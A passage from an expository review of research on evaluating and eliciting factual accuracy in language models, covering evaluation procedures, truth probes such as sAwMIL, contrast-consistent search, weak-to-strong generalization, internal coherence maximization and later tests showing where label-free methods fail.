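Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote *TruthfulQA*, took a more practical approach and asked for research on precise procedures for evaluating factual accuracy. A procedure would give a numerical score to a piece of text in context, such as an answer to a search query. He wanted people to be able to carry it out and to reach the same score as each other, apart from a few unavoidable judgment calls. He also wanted choosing text with high scores to lead to good outcomes.

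The second property reduces random error, since two labellers who follow the same precise steps will seldom disagree. It doesn't reduce systematic error and could increase it. If the rule is to accept whatever two reputable sources support, every labeller will accept a falsehood that two reputable sources repeat. A model trained on the resulting scores would learn to predict whether a claim satisfies the rule.

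In *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, a student project that began as a response to Hilton, Dunn (2024) looked for false claims that would pass such rules. The simplest rule required one reputable source. Stricter versions raised the standard for a reputable source, then required several of them, and finally also required the evaluator to find another one independently, but false claims could still pass all four rules.

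The claim that passed the strictest version was "Scientists have conclusively shown the existence of precognition", meaning paranormal knowledge of future events. Dunn found direct or indirect support for it in a specialist dictionary, a CBC news article, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and two books by academics. Supporting sources also dominated the search results, perhaps because believers use the word "precognition" more than sceptics do. The example shows that adding sources may not help when the sources share a bias. It doesn't show how often ordinary false claims would pass, because Dunn built it to defeat the procedure and counted ambiguous passages as support.

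A stated procedure still has an advantage over labellers' unexplained opinions, because anyone can read it, look for claims it would misjudge, and revise it. Bias in those opinions is much harder to find.

### Do detectors find more than the labels?

Several results suggest that detectors don't simply copy their labels. Obeso and colleagues' probes transferred to mathematical solutions and to text by other models. They also agreed slightly more with Claude Opus 4's labels than with Claude 4 Sonnet's, which would be surprising if they had mainly learned Sonnet's mistakes. The internal filter in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* did better than the checker that supplied its labels, though perhaps partly because it favoured simpler claims.

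In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue that a probe trained on human labels may capture the labelling choices instead of what the model has learned. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no basis for classifying it as false. They also object to the common assumptions that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one direction in the activations and that the last token of a statement contains the signal.

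They tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, including base and chat versions. Their three datasets contain about 22,700 short statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some are true and some are false, and many contain "not". A third group uses invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so the model has no basis for treating these statements as true or false.

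Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared six methods. One asked the model directly. Three were linear probes trained on the last token to separate true from false statements, which answered "neither" when they couldn't assign just one of those labels. The other two were trained on all three classes, true, false and neither. One of them also used the last token, while the other, the researchers' own sAwMIL, uses every token in the statement.

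sAwMIL first trains a classifier on whole statements and uses it to find the tokens with the strongest signal for a class. It keeps only tokens from the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and trains a final classifier on them. Like Obeso and colleagues' span-max loss, this lets a few tokens account for the label of a longer stretch of text. A separate probe for each class allows "true" and "false" to have different directions.

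The two-class probes did moderately well on the subject they were trained on and worse on the other two. They often confidently classified statements with invented names as true or false. In some settings they did worse than simply asking the models, although the models' answers leaned heavily towards one class. sAwMIL was more accurate and transferred better.

The researchers also found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites. If they were, the cosine of the angle between them would be −1, but it was clearly higher. Their effective rank would be about 1 if both directions lay on one line and 2 if they were fully independent. It was 1.93 for sAwMIL.

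The researchers tested whether the directions influence what a model writes by shifting the activation just before the final word and measuring the change in that word's probability. They compared the correct word with a random one to separate an effect on truth from a general disturbance. The standardized effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL and 0.16 for the simplest probe. A third probe, TTPD, reached 0.41 but transferred poorly between subjects. A direction can therefore influence a model's output without being a reliable sign of truth.

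These results are good evidence against treating any direction that separates true from false statements as a general truth detector. The evidence for a third signal is weaker. The two best methods had an advantage because they were trained on examples of "neither" and the others were not. The third signal may also reflect an unfamiliar name, such as "Staakess", instead of missing knowledge about the claim that contains it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation and that they tested only simple English statements.

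Transfer also can't show that a probe detects truth rather than expert opinion. Maps, drug databases and mathematical answer keys contain what experts accept, which in these tests is almost always true. A probe for "an expert would agree" would therefore transfer just as well as a probe for "this is true". Only claims where expert opinion and truth differ could distinguish the two probes.

### Consistency between a claim and its negation

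If labels can be wrong in systematic ways, one response is to use fewer of them. Burns and colleagues tried to do without them in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true. A program turns each question into a pair, such as "Was Marie Curie born in Warsaw? Yes" and "Was Marie Curie born in Warsaw? No". It then trains a probe on the model's activations to minimize

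$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),p(x^-)\}^2$$

where $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$ are the probe's scores for the "Yes" and "No" versions. The first term is zero when the scores add up to 1. The second is small when one of the scores is close to zero, which prevents the probe from giving everything 0.5. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01, two scores of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, and two scores of 0.9 have a loss of 1.45.

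The method assumes that few features of a text other than its truth behave this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the question can behave this way. For example, a probe could score the "Yes" version 1 and the "No" version 0 whenever the question mentions a city, and do the reverse otherwise. Both terms of the loss would then be zero. The proof shows that such a probe has the lowest possible loss, but not that training would find it.

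Experiments showed that training a CCS probe sometimes picks up a feature unrelated to the correct answer. In one, Chinchilla, an older model with 70 billion parameters, had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random, many of the probes learned to tell the two words apart, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance.

Another experiment came closer to the human simulator. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. These prompts exaggerate Alice's importance. A model trained to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when she repeated her opinion several times. But a model that learned from human writing presumably represents many people's opinions, and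 those also obey the rule that a claim and its negation can't both be right.

### Strong models and weak labels

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) used labels that were expected to be poor. A weaker model labelled the training data for a stronger one, standing in for people who supervise a system more capable than themselves. The researchers hoped the strong model would use what it had learned in pretraining to do the task properly, instead of learning to predict the weaker model's labels.

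This assumes that the strong model learns the intended task before it learns the errors. The researchers found that strong models appeared to overfit to the weak model's errors, and they suggested that stopping training earlier might help. In the example of the 1,000 claims, early stopping would help if the model learned to match the 855 ordinary labels before the 45 labels on misconceptions. But it is difficult to choose when to stop without some trustworthy labels.

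### Labels that a model can predict from one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label its own training data. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-\mathcal I(D)$$

Here $y_i$ is the label for claim $x_i$, and $P$ is the probability the model assigns to that label given all the other claims and their labels. $\mathcal I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as when two different answers to the same question are both labelled "true", and $\alpha$ is a weight. Without the penalty for contradictions, the program could get a high score by giving every claim the same label. The search typically starts with eight random labels, adds or changes one at a time, repairs any contradictions,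 and usually keeps a change only if the score rises.

On TruthfulQA and the math problems in GSM8K, finetuning on these labels worked as well as finetuning on the reference labels. The method identified whether a man or a woman had written a blog post with 80% accuracy, compared with about 60% for people. The researchers also used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about the same as one trained with human labels, but it scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

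ICM assumes that truth is the concept that makes the labels easiest to predict from one another. When the researchers defined a "better" poem as one that mentions the sun, the method did no better than chance, because nothing in the model connects the sun with quality. The method could also produce labels that match a widespread belief instead of the truth, because labels that follow what biographies usually state about Marie Curie would be as easy to predict from one another as labels that follow the facts, and perhaps easier.

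*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for such methods. It treats coherence as a preference for answers to which the pretrained model assigns high probability, and argues that this model is the best guide available because it was trained on the most data. This is a reason to expect good results on average, but the data consists largely of what people wrote, so the argument gives little assurance where many people make the same mistake.

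### Later tests of label-free methods

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods come close to ICM. Showing the model a few examples with *random* labels closed 53–93% of the gap between showing it no examples and showing it many correctly labelled ones. The examples seem to help mainly by showing the model what the task is. With more than ten times as much training data, correct labels improved accuracy by about another 10 points, while the simple label-free methods mostly either didn't improve or collapsed.

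They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code. On one dataset, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and without correct labels nobody would know when to stop. The *TruthfulQA* result would be the most relevant to popular misconceptions, but it may be inflated because the consistency check grouped answers that had the same reference label, so one obviously false answer could reveal the labels of the others.

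Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) made the tests harder in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested several methods on Llama 3.1 models, including CCS and a substitute for ICM that needs less compute. Another method, easy-to-hard generalization, trains a probe on claims whose labels are certain, such as which of two numbers is larger, and applies it to harder claims. This is close to the strategy that Christiano and colleagues began with, and it relies on the probe learning truth in general from the easy claims.

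In one test, a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, with the solution chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Another test used statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with one set of labels for accuracy and another for political leaning. When the prompt was about accuracy, the predictions of nearly every method still matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels.

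Training data with few or no bad examples also caused problems. The researchers trained the methods on computer commands, either 99% or all of which were safe, then tested whether the methods could tell malicious commands from safe ones. Only easy-to-hard generalization with the 70-billion-parameter model had an AUC above 0.75. Its AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model. Factual errors are also rare in carefully written text, so a label-free method trained on an encyclopedia might have a similar problem.

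A final test mixed mathematical solutions with statements of political values, which have no agreed truth value. The methods were about as confident about the political statements as about the mathematics. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's two-class probes were similarly confident about invented cities. Combining several probes, or adding easy labelled claims to a label-free method, sometimes helped but didn't reliably solve any of these problems. Canavan and colleagues could measure the failures only because they had correct labels for their tests. A developer would not have such labels for claims that nobody can check, so the same failures could go unnoticed.
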